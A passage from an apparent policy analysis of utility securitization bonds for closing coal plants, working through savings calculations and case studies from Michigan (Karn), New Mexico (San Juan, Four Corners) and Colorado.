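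Present-value tests can also be too easy to pass. Saber Partners warns that the bonds will always show a saving against the utility's cost of capital, even when their interest rate is needlessly high. In the example, an 8% bond over 15 years would still save $29 million at a 9% discount rate. A commission that asked only whether the bonds saved money would approve it, although customers would be paying an interest rate three percentage points higher than necessary. Saber recommends comparing the bonds' interest rate with the rate on AAA corporate bonds instead.

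### What customers would otherwise have paid

Every saving calculated so far depends on the utility otherwise earning 9% on the closed plant. Missouri's consumer advocate argued that, without bonds, Ameren should instead recover the balance over time with no return, because a closed plant is no longer "used and useful". On those terms, customers in the example would pay $33.3 million a year, or $500 million in all. The 15-year bond would then cost them $223 million more and would not save them money at any discount rate.

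The commission admitted that it had allowed no return in the few earlier cases where it considered special treatment for plants that closed early. It used the full cost of capital anyway, because it read the state's securitization law as requiring a comparison with traditional financing as well as traditional recovery. It therefore measured the official saving against a return that it might never have granted. The commission's reading of the law may still be sound, and the advocate accepted that its own approach would make the bonds pointless.

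*The Office of the Public Counsel's Initial Brief* (Williams, 2024) put the charges at about $780 million over 15 years, to repay the roughly $520 million of bonds that Ameren wanted to sell. Ameren claimed a saving of about $76 million in present value, based on its own comparison.

The saving grows by about $31 million, discounted at 5%, for each percentage point above the bond rate that the commission would otherwise have allowed the utility to earn. If the commission would have allowed 7% instead of 9%, the saving falls from $123 million to $62 million. At 5%, the bond rate, there is no saving, so the commission could do as well for customers without bonds by limiting the utility to that return. But the utility would then have to wait 15 years for its money and trust future commissions to keep approving the charges, so it would have much less reason to agree to the closure.

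The Missouri commission did apply a lower return to the short period between the plant's closure and the bond sale. Ameren asked to earn its full cost of capital, but the commission allowed only the expected bond rate, 5.59%, so that customers would not pay a shareholder profit on an idle plant.

Advocates also use different comparisons for different plants. RMI's *Securitization in Action* reports savings of $25 million for Missouri's Asbury plant against traditional financing, and $63 million for Idaho Power's share of the Jim Bridger plant against accelerated depreciation. The choice of comparison matters. If the utility in the example collected the $500 million over five years, customers would pay $145 million in the first year but $635 million in all, $88 million less than with the 15-year bond. Compared with this faster schedule, the bond's saving at a 5% discount rate would be $54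 million instead of $123 million. At 9% it would stay at $112 million, because any repayment schedule that pays a 9% return has the same present value at that rate.

The case for the bonds is weaker when the utility earns no return on the cost. RMI's *Electricity Affordability Toolkit* (2025) notes that utilities usually pass storm repairs and similar expenses straight through to customers. Bonds can spread such a cost over many years and prevent a sudden increase in bills, but the interest may raise the total customers pay.

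### Fees and deferred taxes

Lawyers, underwriters, rating agencies and advisers charge fees when the bonds are sold, and the issuing company has yearly expenses until they are repaid. In its Georgia analysis, RMI assumed upfront fees of $3 million plus 0.7% of the amount raised, and yearly fees of $300,000 plus 0.05%. For the $500 million example, these fees add about $1.2 million to each year's charge and reduce the 9% present-value saving from $112 million to about $102 million. The estimates for Rush Island were similar, at $6.2 million to issue the bonds and almost $0.8 million a year to run them.

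Because part of the cost is fixed, it takes a larger share of the saving on small deals. On a $50 million balance, RMI's assumed fees would take nearly half of the saving.

Deferred taxes can also reduce the balance on which the utility earns its return. Tax law lets a utility deduct the cost of a plant faster than customers pay for it, so in the plant's early years customers pay for income taxes the utility does not yet owe. The utility holds that money as an interest-free loan, known as accumulated deferred income taxes, and commissions normally subtract it from the balance that earns a return. If the loan were $100 million in the example, ordinary recovery would cost $9 million less in the first year, and a comparison that left this out would overstate what the bonds save.

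Missouri's law requires the utility to credit customers with the present value of the tax benefit, which reduces the bond amount. For Rush Island, the commission rejected Ameren's calculation method and set the credit at $87 million to $89 million, depending on the closing date. The commission authorized bonds of about $470 million, before carrying costs and its own advisers' fees.

### Cheaper financing and cheaper power

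The example so far leaves out the cost of electricity. Customers may also save money if replacement power is cheaper than running the plant, but that saving doesn't depend on how the utility recovers its balance.

For the $433 million plant from the first section, Varadarajan and colleagues calculate that bonds and purchased wind power cut the first-year cost from $55 to $30 per megawatt-hour. Cheaper power accounts for $14 of the $25 reduction, and the bonds for the other $11. Over 20 years, the average cost drops from $57 to $35, with cheaper power accounting for $17 of the saving and the bonds for only $5. These figures somewhat understate the savings from the bonds, because the $515 million they raise also pays for decommissioning and help for workers. Even so, most of the long-run saving comes from replacing an expensive plant, and the bonds mainly prevent bills from jumping while that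 happens.

Published figures often combine the savings from refinancing with those from cheaper replacement power. RMI says that using bonds to close New Mexico's San Juan plant and investing in renewable replacements saved customers nearly $80 million in 2023. On the example's terms, the balance would have to be about $1.3 billion for refinancing alone to save that much in its first year. Cheaper replacement power therefore probably accounts for much of the total.

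RMI's Georgia study isolates the financing saving by comparing a ten-year bond with ten years of ordinary recovery for a $557 million balance at Plant Wansley, which had already closed. The bond saves $103 million in present value, or 18% of the balance.

Refinancing lowers the cost of the old investment whether or not closing the plant was a good idea, so combining its savings with the change in power costs can hide a bad closure. Suppose the plant in the $500 million example generates 3 million megawatt-hours a year. If replacement power costs $14 less per megawatt-hour, customers save another $42 million a year. If it costs $14 more, they lose $42 million a year, which is more than the $30 million the bonds save them in the first year.

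### What the utility gives up and how it earns it back

In the example, shareholders give up $24.4 million of after-tax profit in the first year and $195 million over 15 years. These figures overstate the harm, because shareholders also get their money back early and can invest it elsewhere. They would lose nothing if they could earn the same 9.75% at similar risk, and about $23 million in present value if they could earn only 8%. Shareholders lose to the extent that commissions allow a higher return than they need, which Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found to be common.

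Managers may care more about reported profit, which drops as soon as the balance leaves the books. For the $433 million plant, Varadarajan and colleagues find that using bonds and buying wind power would change the utility's expected earnings from $3.30 per megawatt-hour to a loss of $0.96. They conclude that a utility is unlikely to do this voluntarily unless it has another pressing reason.

The usual remedy, which advocates call capital recycling, is to let the utility invest the bond proceeds in new equipment. If the utility in the example spends its $500 million on a new plant with a 30-year life and the same 9% return, its first-year profit returns to $24.4 million. Profit then declines more slowly than before, because customers take twice as long to pay off the new plant.

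Customers then pay for two plants. The new one adds $61.7 million to the first year's bills ($16.7 million of depreciation and $45 million of return). With the $48.2 million bond payment, the total is $109.8 million, compared with $78.3 million for the old plant alone. Ignoring tax credits, bills fall only if the new plant cuts fuel and other running costs by more than $31.5 million a year. A wind farm that replaces expensive coal might do this easily. A new gas plant still needs fuel, and RMI notes that state laws with reinvestment provisions allow utilities to spend the money on gas plants.

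In the version that Varadarajan and colleagues model, the utility builds an $870 million wind farm, twice the investment it gave up. The first-year cost to customers drops to $24 per megawatt-hour, below the $30 they would pay with purchased wind, and the utility's earnings rise to $6.46. But more than 70% of those earnings come from a federal tax credit, so taxpayers pay for much of the apparent gain to the utility and its customers. Congress sharply restricted that credit for new wind farms in 2025. Without it, the utility would need to find cheaper projects or charge customers more to earn the same profit.

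## Michigan's coal bonds under a general refinancing law

Michigan has allowed ratepayer-backed bonds for coal plants since 2013 under Act 142, a law written for another purpose. The act took effect in June 2000 as part of the legislation that let customers choose their power supplier. Utilities first used it to recover the costs of that change, according to *Securitization*, a 2021 brief from the Michigan Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator.

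### What Act 142 requires

The law lets a utility refinance its "qualified costs". These include regulatory assets, which the commission has broad discretion to recognize, and any cost the utility would be unlikely to collect in a competitive market. The fees for selling the bonds also count.

The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Public Service Commission (Excerpt) Act 3 of 1939*, to which Act 142 added its rules, requires the commission to approve an application that passes its tests. Customers must pay less in present value than they would under conventional financing, and they must receive measurable benefits. The charge must be the lowest that market conditions allow and can last at most 15 years. The commission has 90 days to decide.

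None of these tests requires a plant to close. In 2017 the commission approved bonds to pay for ending a contract under which Consumers Energy, one of the state's two largest utilities, bought power from the Palisades nuclear plant. In 2021 it approved bonds for tree trimming. Approval does not oblige a utility to sell the bonds. Consumers decided to keep buying power from Palisades and never used the 2017 order.

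The law also requires the utility to use the proceeds only to refinance or retire debt and shareholders' capital. It cannot invest them directly in a new power plant, which is what advocates of capital recycling suggest, but it can raise new money to do so.

Consumers Energy was the first to use the law for coal. In December 2013 the commission authorized up to $389.6 million of bonds for ten generating units at the Cobb, Weadock and Whiting plants. Seven of them were coal units from the 1940s and 1950s, known as the "Classic 7". Consumers sold the 14-year bonds in 2014. The commission's brief gives savings of more than $100 million for the bonds and the early closures combined, so the savings from refinancing alone can't be determined from that figure.

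### Karn 1 and 2

Consumers had planned to run two coal units at its Karn plant until 2031. In a settlement over its long-term supply plan, which the commission approved in June 2019, it agreed to close them in 2023 and to apply for bonds to recover the undepreciated balance. It applied for the bonds 15 months later. The units closed in 2023 as agreed, but federal orders have kept another Consumers coal plant, J.H. Campbell, open past its planned closing date.

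The Michigan Public Service Commission's *In the matter of the application of Consumers Energy Company* (2020), the financing order for Karn, records a request for up to $702.8 million, with $691.2 million for the balance expected in April 2023 and $11.6 million for fees. The balance included $13.5 million that Consumers had yet to spend on keeping the units running until they closed. The state attorney general, who argued for customers, objected that spending on a plant about to close is an operating cost, which the bonds cannot cover. The commission did remove the $13.5 million, but its reason was to avoid confusion over how much spending it had authorized. It also cut the fees by $1 million, and in December 2020 it approved up to $688.3 million.

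Consumers' witness testified that the bonds would save customers $126 million in total, in present value, and the commission found about $124 million after its cuts. The order's summary of the application and the Citizens Utility Board of Michigan's *Consumers Energy's Application for a Financing Order Approving the Securitization of Costs* both mistakenly give the $126 million as an annual saving. A yearly saving of that size would have been impossible. On the company's assumptions, ordinary recovery over eight years would have cost customers roughly $138 million in the first year and the bonds about $95 million, a difference of a little over $40 million that would then have shrunk every year.

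The parties also disagreed about how long customers should pay. Consumers proposed eight years, to match Karn's original closing date. The attorney general and an association of large businesses wanted 14. With savings discounted at 7.40%, Consumers' cost of capital, the longer bond would have saved $182.5 million, compared with $126 million for the shorter one. As with the 25-year bond in the earlier example, the high discount rate favored the longer term. The longer bond would also have lowered charges by $187 million over the first five years, but it would have raised total interest from about $55 million to $117 million. The commission chose eight years, partly so that customers in the 2030s would not be paying for a coal plant that had closed long before.

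### Forecast and outcome

A financing order does not fix the bonds' interest rate, which depends on the market on the day of the sale. Consumers did not plan to sell the bonds until April 2023, so the order could not lock in the very low rates of 2020, as the attorney general had argued a longer bond would. Hemlock Semiconductor, one of Consumers' customers, called the application premature for this reason. The commission answered that an early order would leave time for appeals and let Consumers choose a good moment to sell. It also noted that the bonds would save customers money at any interest rate below 6.829%.

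Rates rose sharply in the meantime. The issuing company sold $646 million of bonds on December 12, 2023, according to Consumers Energy's *Form 8-K* (2023). That was $42 million below the limit, probably in part because customers kept paying depreciation during the eight-month delay.

The interest rates follow from the repayment schedule in a later filing, Consumers Energy (2025). Every six months, the interest due falls by 2.775% of the principal that customers have just repaid, so the first $250 million of bonds to be repaid must carry 5.55% a year. The schedule implies about 5.2% on the other $396 million.

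| | Forecast in 2020 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bond sale | April 2023 | December 2023 |
| Amount | Up to $688.3 million | $646 million |
| Interest rate | 1.776% on average | 5.55% on $250 million, about 5.2% on $396 million |
| Last scheduled payment | April 2031 | About September 2030 |
| Yearly payments and fees | About $93 million | $116 million |
| Present-value saving | $124 million | About $30 million |

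The approved amount would have cost $93 million a year at the forecast rate over eight years. Instead, $116 million is due in the year to September 2026, even though Consumers borrowed less than approved. The higher interest rate adds about $13 million a year and the shorter term about $15 million, while the smaller amount borrowed saves about $6 million. The Senate Fiscal Agency's *Securitization Charges; Exempt LTILR* gives March 2030 as the final repayment date, but at the current pace customers would still owe one more instalment then.

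The $30 million estimate repeats the commission's comparison for the bonds as sold, with the same 7.40% for both the allowed return and the discount rate. The saving would be larger if Consumers' allowed return had also risen by 2023. Even so, most of the benefit the commission cited in 2020 disappeared before the sale. In the two years to September 2026, customers were due to pay $55.5 million of interest, about as much as the forecast implied for all eight years.

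Most of that increase reflects the market, but the attorney general had also warned about how Consumers would sell the bonds. Citigroup was advising the company on the deal and could also earn fees as an underwriter, the bank that buys the bonds and resells them to investors. The attorney general wanted different firms in the two roles. Consumers replied that few banks knew this market well, and that Citigroup would give the company a rebate if Citigroup did both jobs. The commission sided with Consumers but acknowledged that having one firm do both is generally prohibited in the municipal bond market.

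Citigroup then ran the sale as sole bookrunner, the bank that collects investors' orders, according to Consumers 2023 Securitization Funding LLC's *Pricing Term Sheet* (2023). The Senate agency's analyst, Leaman, lists Citigroup as underwriting $419.9 million of the $646 million. It is hard to tell whether this cost customers anything without comparing the bonds' interest rates with those on AAA corporate bonds at the time. Michigan had no joint team like the one that oversaw Florida's nuclear-plant bonds.

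### What customers pay now

When the Karn charge started, most customers also received a credit that took the plant's balance and depreciation out of their ordinary rates. The credit was to last until the next rate case, when the commission would set new rates without those costs.

The 2025 true-up cut the household charge by 11%, from 0.4556 to 0.4049 cents per kilowatt-hour, starting in October 2025. Consumers expected to collect $124.7 million in the year to September 2025, $3.8 million more than it needed. That surplus reduced what it had to collect the following year from $115.9 million to $112.1 million. At the old charges, it would have collected about $130 million that year. The Michigan Public Service Commission approved the lower charges in a September 2025 order, *In the matter of the application of Consumers Energy Company* (2025).

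A household using 658 kilowatt-hours a month, the average Consumers gave in 2020, would pay $2.66 a month at that rate. It would pay another 74 cents a month for the 2013 bonds, at the rate in a separate July order, the Michigan Public Service Commission's *In the matter of the application of Consumers Energy Company* (2025). Consumers had forecast that the two charges together would make up about 2.8% of an average household's bill. The $3.40 total would be that share of a bill of roughly $120.

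Collections have since run close to plan. Consumers Energy's *Monthly Servicer's Certificate* (2026) shows collections of $34.8 million from February to May 2026, or 31% of the year's target in a third of the year. Those months include spring, when people use less electricity.

The true-up can raise charges more for one class of customers than for customers as a whole, because the commission first assigns each class a share of the cost. If an industrial class lost half its demand, the charge for the rest of that class would double until the commission revised the shares. The business association wanted to cap such increases at 11.1% and have other classes pay the rest. An expert for the attorney general and the Citizens Utility Board objected that households would get no matching relief when their use rose, as it had during the pandemic. The commission rejected the cap. Instead, Consumers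 applies the most recently approved shares at each true-up, which limits how long a shrinking class pays the extra cost.

### Hemlock's appeal

Hemlock Semiconductor makes purified silicon for computer chips and solar panels and uses more electricity at a single site than any other Consumers customer. A 2018 law lets Michigan utilities offer large industrial customers a long-term price based on the cost of a specific power plant. Hemlock signed a 20-year contract that started in January 2021, with a price based on the cost of Consumers' Zeeland plant.

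Hemlock expected the Karn charge to cost it $42 million over eight years, or $28 million in present value. Other customers would receive the bill credit because their rates had included Karn's costs, but Hemlock would not, because its new rate left those costs out. By its own calculation, Hemlock would lose $28 million and everyone else would gain $154 million, for a net gain equal to the $126 million saving that Consumers claimed. The commission held that the bonds only had to benefit customers as a whole.

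In the Michigan Court of Appeals' *In re Application of Consumers Energy Company for a Financing Order*, Hemlock argued that it should be exempt because the 2018 law tied its price to Zeeland. Its contract required it to pay surcharges "associated with the provision of electric service", but Hemlock said a closed plant provides no service. It also noted that the commission had exempted customers already buying power from other suppliers.

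The court rejected these arguments in November 2021. It noted that the 2018 law allows contracts to include other terms, and that Hemlock had agreed to pay applicable surcharges. The sample invoice attached to the contract listed the charge for the 2013 bonds. Unlike the exempt customers, Hemlock still bought its power from Consumers. Consumers supplied that power from all of its plants and used Zeeland's costs only to calculate the price.

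The court could consider only whether the financing order was lawful and within the commission's authority, so the ruling leaves the order's fairness more open than its legality. The commission's staff had said that either outcome would be reasonable. The commission denied Hemlock the credit because Hemlock's rate contained no Karn costs, but still charged it for Karn. The best argument for the decision is that Hemlock was a Consumers customer while Karn was running, and an exemption would have shifted its share of the remaining cost to other customers.

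Some customers are also exempt from Michigan's charge, although it is called "non-bypassable." Those who were already with another supplier on December 17, 2020, do not pay it unless they return to Consumers. Customers who switched later still owe it.

State senators later considered a bill to exempt contracts like Hemlock's. No exemption had taken effect by the 2025 true-up, which assigned Hemlock's rate class $5.3 million for the year. Hemlock held the only contract of that kind when it appealed.

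### DTE's coal plants

In June 2021 the commission authorized DTE Electric, the utility for the Detroit area, to sell up to $235.8 million of bonds. Up to $156.9 million was for tree trimming, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Michigan PSC approves $235.8M securitization of costs*, and another $73.2 million was for River Rouge, a coal plant dating from 1958. The article calls the $73.2 million the cost of decommissioning the plant, but the commission's brief identifies it as DTE's remaining investment there.

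The commission created two charges because different groups of customers were responsible for the two costs. Everyone who uses DTE's wires pays for the tree trimming for up to five years, while only those who also buy their power from DTE pay for the River Rouge coal plant, for up to 14 years. The commission expected the bonds to save customers more than $27 million in total for both.

River Rouge had already closed when the commission approved the bonds. DTE also closed two larger coal plants, St. Clair and Trenton Channel, in 2022 before refinancing them with about $600 million of bonds in 2023.

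## New Mexico's bonds for the San Juan coal plant

New Mexico wrote a law specifically for coal, the Energy Transition Act, whereas Michigan used a general refinancing law for its coal plants. The governor signed the act in March 2019. Its definitions fit one utility, Public Service Company of New Mexico (PNM), and its shares of two plants, San Juan and Four Corners. PNM closed San Juan in September 2022 but did not sell the bonds until November 2023, and meanwhile kept charging customers for the closed plant. Regulators refused to let PNM leave Four Corners.

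### What the act pays for

The New Mexico Legislature's *Senate Bill 489* (2019), which became the act, let a utility that ran a coal plant itself use the bonds if it abandoned the plant before 2023, terms that suited San Juan. If another company ran the plant, as at Four Corners, the utility had until the end of 2031. To "abandon" a plant, in regulatory terms, means to stop using it to serve customers. The plant could keep burning coal under another owner, and this became a real possibility at both plants.

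The bonds could cover abandonment costs of up to $375 million or 150% of the undepreciated balance, whichever was lower. Within this limit, up to $30 million could go to dismantling the plant and restoring the mine, and up to $20 million to severance pay and job training. Beyond this limit, the bonds also covered financing fees and a payment to the state, worth 5.5% of the bonds, to help displaced workers and bring new businesses to the area. The law divides this payment among three funds, including one run by the state's Indian Affairs Department. Electricity customers repay all of this with interest, so the state budget doesn't pay for the local aid.

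The bill set two other conditions. It steered up to 450 megawatts of new generation to the school district where the old plant stood, to replace some of the lost tax base. A utility that used the bonds also had to cut the average emissions of its power supply to 400 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour by 2023 and 200 pounds by 2032. Coal plants typically emit more than 2,000 pounds per megawatt-hour.

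The commission lost much of its usual discretion. It had to approve any application that met the requirements, and it could not order a utility to issue bonds or penalize one for choosing to recover its costs in the ordinary way. The bonds could also repay any investment that customers were already paying for in January 2019, which left little room to argue later that the utility should never have made it.

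The commission kept some discretion because the bonds pay for estimated costs, which the utility must later reconcile with what it actually spends. The commission concluded that it could disallow imprudent spending by PNM at that stage. It would have to do so by lowering PNM's ordinary rates, because the bond charge is irrevocable. Another provision of the same legislation guarantees recovery of a plant's balance, but the commission read it as covering only plants that the commission itself orders a utility to replace with cleaner ones.

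### PNM's application and the 2020 order

PNM was already planning to leave San Juan when the legislature took up the bill. In January 2019 the commission set a March 1 deadline for PNM's application to leave the plant. PNM asked the New Mexico Supreme Court to block the deadline, expressly so that it could apply after the new law took effect, and the court suspended the deadline while it considered the request. The act took effect on June 14, and PNM applied on July 1.

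It asked for $360.1 million of bonds, as the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Final Order on Request for Issuance of a Financing Order* (2020) records:

| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| PNM's undepreciated balance in San Juan | $283.0 million |
| Dismantling the plant and restoring the mine | $28.6 million |
| Severance pay and job training | $20.0 million |
| State fund for displaced workers | $12.1 million |
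| Fees for the bonds and the closure case | $8.7 million |
| State fund for economic development | $5.9 million |
| State fund for Indian affairs | $1.8 million |
| Total | $360.1 million |

About 11% of the money was for workers and nearby communities. The state attorney general wanted to remove $5.4 million of the severance and training costs, but the commission authorized the full amount on April 1, 2020.

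New Energy Economy, a consumer and environmental group, objected that PNM had promised only the "lowest market-clearing" interest rate. The group said this meant whatever rate would sell the bonds, which might not be the lowest that customers could get. The commission accepted the testimony of PNM's expert, whom no other witness had contradicted. The act let the commission spend up to $300,000 on outside bond lawyers to help its staff check the deal. It never hired them, according to the New Mexico Attorney General's *Motion for Declaratory Order and Supporting Brief* (2023), so nobody with a duty to customers would oversee the pricing, whereas Florida's commission had its own team take part in the pricing of its bonds.

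Two other part-owners of San Juan worried that the plant might not close, because the city of Farmington hoped to take it over and fit it with carbon capture equipment. They wanted PNM to show how it would protect its customers from the financial risks of a transfer. The commission didn't require any specific safeguards because it considered Farmington's project too uncertain.

### The constitutional challenge

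New Energy Economy and another group, Citizens for Fair Rates and the Environment, appealed to the state supreme court. They complained mainly that the act gave PNM "the right to name its price". The commission had to approve PNM's estimates and, as the groups read the law, could never disallow the actual costs. They argued that this denied customers due process and took away the commission's constitutional responsibility for regulating utilities.

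The New Mexico Supreme Court rejected both arguments in January 2022, in *Citizens for Fair Rates and the Environment v. NMPRC*. The court held that customers are entitled to notice and a hearing, and that the groups had participated fully in the case. But customers have no right to a fixed rate, so the act needed only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, and balancing the interests of customers and investors was such a purpose. The state constitution makes the commission responsible for regulating utilities "as provided by law", which lets the legislature decide how the commission regulates them. Disallowing imprudent costs is one accepted method of setting rates, but the constitution does not require it.

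The court declined to decide whether the act itself lets the commission disallow costs, because the commission had not yet refused any of PNM's spending and so there was no concrete dispute. New Mexico's legislature can therefore forbid this kind of review, but whether it did so in 2019 is unsettled.

The groups also relied on a rule against changing the law in the middle of a pending case, since the commission had opened its San Juan case before the act passed. The court had already addressed this argument in 2020, when it held that only a utility's request can start an abandonment case and ordered the commission to apply the act. It also rejected a claim that the act was an improper special law because it could apply only to PNM. The court agreed that the law was special but found that utilities leaving coal plants were an unusual enough group to justify one.

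The court also rejected the groups' claim that the act broke an earlier settlement over San Juan. The court presumes that a statute sets policy, which the legislature can change, unless the legislature clearly states that it is creating contract rights. It found no such rights for customers in the settlement. The bondholders' position looks much stronger under the same test, because New Mexico expressly "pledges to and agrees with" them in the state pledge.

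### Charging for a closed plant

PNM shut one of San Juan's two remaining units on June 30, 2022, and the other on September 30. In its application, it had planned to sell the bonds "as promptly as possible" after the plant closed, court review of the order ended, and the SEC and rating agencies finished their work. By early 2022, it planned instead to wait until its next general rate change, in January 2024.

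The delay was profitable because ordinary rates stay in place until the next rate case, even after a plant closes, and PNM's still included $98.3 million a year for San Juan. PNM had agreed in the financing case to credit customers for those costs, but only once it began collecting the bond charge, so postponing the bonds also postponed the credit.

PNM argued that the financing order set no date and that the act required only an estimate of when it would sell the bonds. Its critics replied that this reading had an absurd result, because the act fixed the amount of the bonds at the plant's balance on the day it closed. In theory, PNM could go on collecting that balance through ordinary rates until customers had paid it off, then sell bonds and collect the same amount again. PNM was right that neither the order nor the act set a deadline, but legislators are unlikely to have meant to leave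 the date entirely to the utility.

Three advocacy groups complained to the commission in February 2022. On June 29, the day before the first unit closed, the commission ruled that PNM's plan violated both the act and the financing order. It ordered immediate customer credits totaling about $128 million and told PNM to pay the three state funds in advance. PNM appealed the next day. It had advanced $8.9 million for mine workers in March, and it paid the state funds in July. The supreme court suspended the credits in September, after customers had received $1.2 million.

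In March 2023, the attorney general and Western Resource Advocates, an environmental group that had defended the act in court, asked the commission to declare that PNM had lost the right to sell the bonds by waiting too long. That ruling would have forced PNM to recover its $283 million through a rate case, without the act's guarantees. Even an unresolved dispute was a serious problem for PNM, because its own expert had testified that every bond sale needs a legal opinion that the sale complies with the act and the order.

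The parties settled in August 2023, on terms set out in PNM's *Unopposed Joint Motion for Abeyance and Remand to Implement Settlement* (2023). PNM would credit customers $115 million over 12 months, on top of the $1.2 million, and all parties would accept its authority to issue the bonds. PNM could not recover its legal costs for the dispute, $734,390 of which it had planned to include in the bonds.

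PNM also had to compensate customers if the bonds' average interest rate exceeded 5.5%. Customers would still pay the full charge, and PNM would separately refund the excess. The New Mexico Department of Justice called this a cap when it announced the commission's approval, but the requirement did not limit what investors could earn. A cap on the charge itself would have undermined the irrevocable right that investors were buying.

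### Who paid for the delay

The issuing company sold $343.2 million of bonds on November 7, 2023, about $17 million less than the order allowed. According to PNM's *Prospectus*, $175 million of them pay 5.643% and have an average life of ten years. The other $168.2 million pay 6.028% and have an average life of just over 21 years, with the last payment scheduled for August 2048.

Households pay one of two charges, depending on whether they use more or less than 900 kilowatt-hours a month. Larger businesses pay according to their peak demand. PNM Energy Transition Bond Company I's *Pricing Term Sheet* (2023) estimates that even if the forecasts behind the charges were 15% too high throughout, the true-ups would keep the average repayment date within about a day of the planned date.

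The repayment schedule implies payments of $26.7 million a year. When the commission approved the bonds in 2020, PNM had assumed an average rate of about 3.38%. It later reported the rates the bonds would have carried on two dates in 2022, each about a month after a unit closed. The table applies each of these rates to the $343.2 million, keeping the actual repayment dates and discounting at 5.5%.

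| Interest rate | Yearly payment | Extra cost of the actual bonds, in present value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.38%, assumed for the 2020 order | $20.7 million | $80 million |
| 4.675%, on July 29, 2022 | $23.7 million | $40 million |
| 5.5%, the settlement threshold | $25.7 million | $13 million |
| 5.92%, on October 28, 2022 | $26.8 million | −$1 million |
| Actual bonds | $26.7 million | – |

The bonds cost $6 million a year more than assumed in 2020, but the delay caused little of that increase. PNM could not have sold them in 2020, when the plant was still running and the court challenge had barely begun. By late October 2022, they would have cost as much as they did a year later. A sale in July 2022 would have saved $40 million, but half of San Juan was still operating then. The fairest comparison is with a sale soon after the September closure, when the rate was probably between the July and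 October levels.

PNM had expected rates to fall. In April 2022, its expert cited a forecast from Moody's, a rating agency, that yields on the highest-rated corporate bonds would drop to 2.80% by December 2023.

Customers bear the increase from 3.38% to 5.5%, which has a present value of about $67 million, and PNM must cover the rest. The bonds' average rate, weighted by the amount borrowed, is 5.83%. Because that is below 6%, the settlement called for a single refund in present value, which would be roughly $11 million to $13 million, depending on how the average is calculated.

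The money that PNM collected for the closed plant mattered more. The commission had ordered $128 million of credits. The attorney general, citing the commission's order, said PNM had kept $134 million in revenue because of the delay. Customers got back $116 million, much of it a year or more after they had paid it. But they paid no interest on the bonds for the 13 months after the plant closed, while PNM carried the balance. Putting off a $343 million debt for about a year without interest was worth around $18 million to them.

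With the interest refund included, customers probably ended up about as well off as if PNM had sold the bonds in late October 2022. Without the settlement, they would have been more than $100 million worse off. The act contained no deadline that would have prevented that loss, and customers recovered the money only because advocacy groups complained and the commission acted.

Refinancing can account for almost none of the nearly $80 million in savings that RMI attributes to San Juan in 2023, because the bonds existed for only the last six weeks of that year.

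### Why PNM could not leave Four Corners

PNM also owns 13% of Four Corners, a coal plant on the Navajo Nation that Arizona Public Service operates. In January 2021, PNM applied to sell its share to the Navajo Transitional Energy Company and to recover the costs of leaving through bonds. PNM was then seeking approval for a merger with a subsidiary of the energy company Iberdrola, and one condition was that PNM show it was moving away from coal, according to The Journal's *New Mexico court upholds decision keeping utility from transferring shares*.

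The sale would have removed coal from PNM's supply without closing the plant, and PNM's customers would have spent years repaying bonds while the plant kept burning coal. Environmental advocates feared that the sale could prolong the plant's life because the buyer had an interest in keeping it open, NM Political Report noted. The buyer owned the mine that supplied the plant, according to the Sierra Club Rio Grande Chapter's *GREAT NEWS* (2023). The Sierra Club opposed the sale.

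The commission rejected the application in December 2021 on narrower grounds, against its hearing examiner's recommendation. The act lets a utility seek approval for replacement power later if its application "identifies adequate potential new resources". PNM had offered computer modeling based on "generic placeholders", drawn partly from bids it received in 2017 for replacing San Juan. By the time of the hearing it had actual bids for replacing Four Corners but did not identify them. The commission wanted to see them, particularly because some of the San Juan replacements were running late.

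PNM argued on appeal that the commission had read "potential" to mean "actual". The New Mexico Supreme Court disagreed in *Public Service Company of New Mexico v. New Mexico Public Regulation Commission* (2023). It held that the commission had asked only which bids PNM was considering, and that judging whether they would provide reliable service was part of the commission's job. So the duty to approve bonds is limited, because a utility first needs permission to leave the plant, and the commission can refuse if it doubts that the replacement power would be reliable.

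PNM could have submitted a new application with the missing information. Argus Media reported after the ruling that the company's exit from coal might be delayed from the end of 2024 to 2031, when the plant was due to close.

The refusal kept PNM's Four Corners investment under ordinary regulation, so the commission could still review whether PNM should have made it. In PNM's next rate case, the commission found that the company had been imprudent to stay in the plant after 2016 and help pay for new pollution controls. Jeremy Fisher, testifying for the Sierra Club, estimated that this would cost customers an extra $238.7 million between 2017 and 2036. The commission disallowed $84.8 million. Together with a lower return that PNM had agreed to earlier, the penalty totaled $113 million.

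The commission stopped short of the full amount because the question had gone unresolved since 2017 through no particular party's fault, and because PNM had tried to leave. PNM had estimated that its exit would save customers between $30 million and $300 million over 20 years. The attorney general's office and other customer representatives appealed, arguing that customers should not pay for any of PNM's imprudence. In September 2025, the New Mexico Supreme Court upheld the smaller penalty in *New Energy Economy, Inc. v. New Mexico Public Regulation Commission*, which leaves customers with slightly more than half of the estimated harm. Customers might have had to bear all of it if the commission had approved the bonds in 2021.

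## Colorado's law, which utilities may choose not to use

Colorado passed its coal bond law in the same year as New Mexico, and its utility commission chose an adviser for such deals, Saber Partners, in 2023. But no utility appears to have sold a bond under the law for a coal plant. COPRRR's *2025 Sunset Review* (2025), an official evaluation of the commission, discusses the law's limits without mentioning a sale. In April 2026, Colorado Politics' *Regulators could force Xcel customers to pay for troubled Comanche 3* (2026) still treated bonds for the state's largest coal unit as a future possibility.

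### What the act requires

The Colorado Energy Impact Bond Act took effect in May 2019. An earlier bill passed the House in 2017 but failed in the Senate, according to Energy Innovation's *Securitization Brief* (2020). The 2019 version passed alongside ambitious targets for cutting carbon emissions.

Colorado Revised Statutes' *Financing orders* lets a utility apply for the bonds "in its sole discretion", so a utility can close a plant without applying. If the commission regulates the utility, the commission must already have approved the plant's closure. The current text also allows bonds for other approved projects, such as wildfire protection, but not for wildfire damages that a utility owes.

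The application has to estimate the costs, the charge and the savings. It must also propose how to divide the charge among classes of customers, including those with special contracts, which was the issue in Hemlock's appeal in Michigan.

Colorado Revised Statutes' *Issuance of financing orders* (2020) lists what the commission must find before it approves the bonds. The closing costs must be reasonable, and customers must receive "substantial, tangible, and quantifiable" present-value savings, or other benefits, beyond what they would get without the bonds. The bonds must also either lower customers' overall costs or reduce the effect on their bills. A long bond could therefore qualify by lowering bills now, even if customers paid more in total.

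Colorado's commission has more control over the terms than New Mexico's. It can add conditions in the public interest and grant something different from what the utility requested. Its financing order must also specify when the utility will issue the bonds. New Mexico's order set no date, which let PNM keep charging customers for a closed plant.

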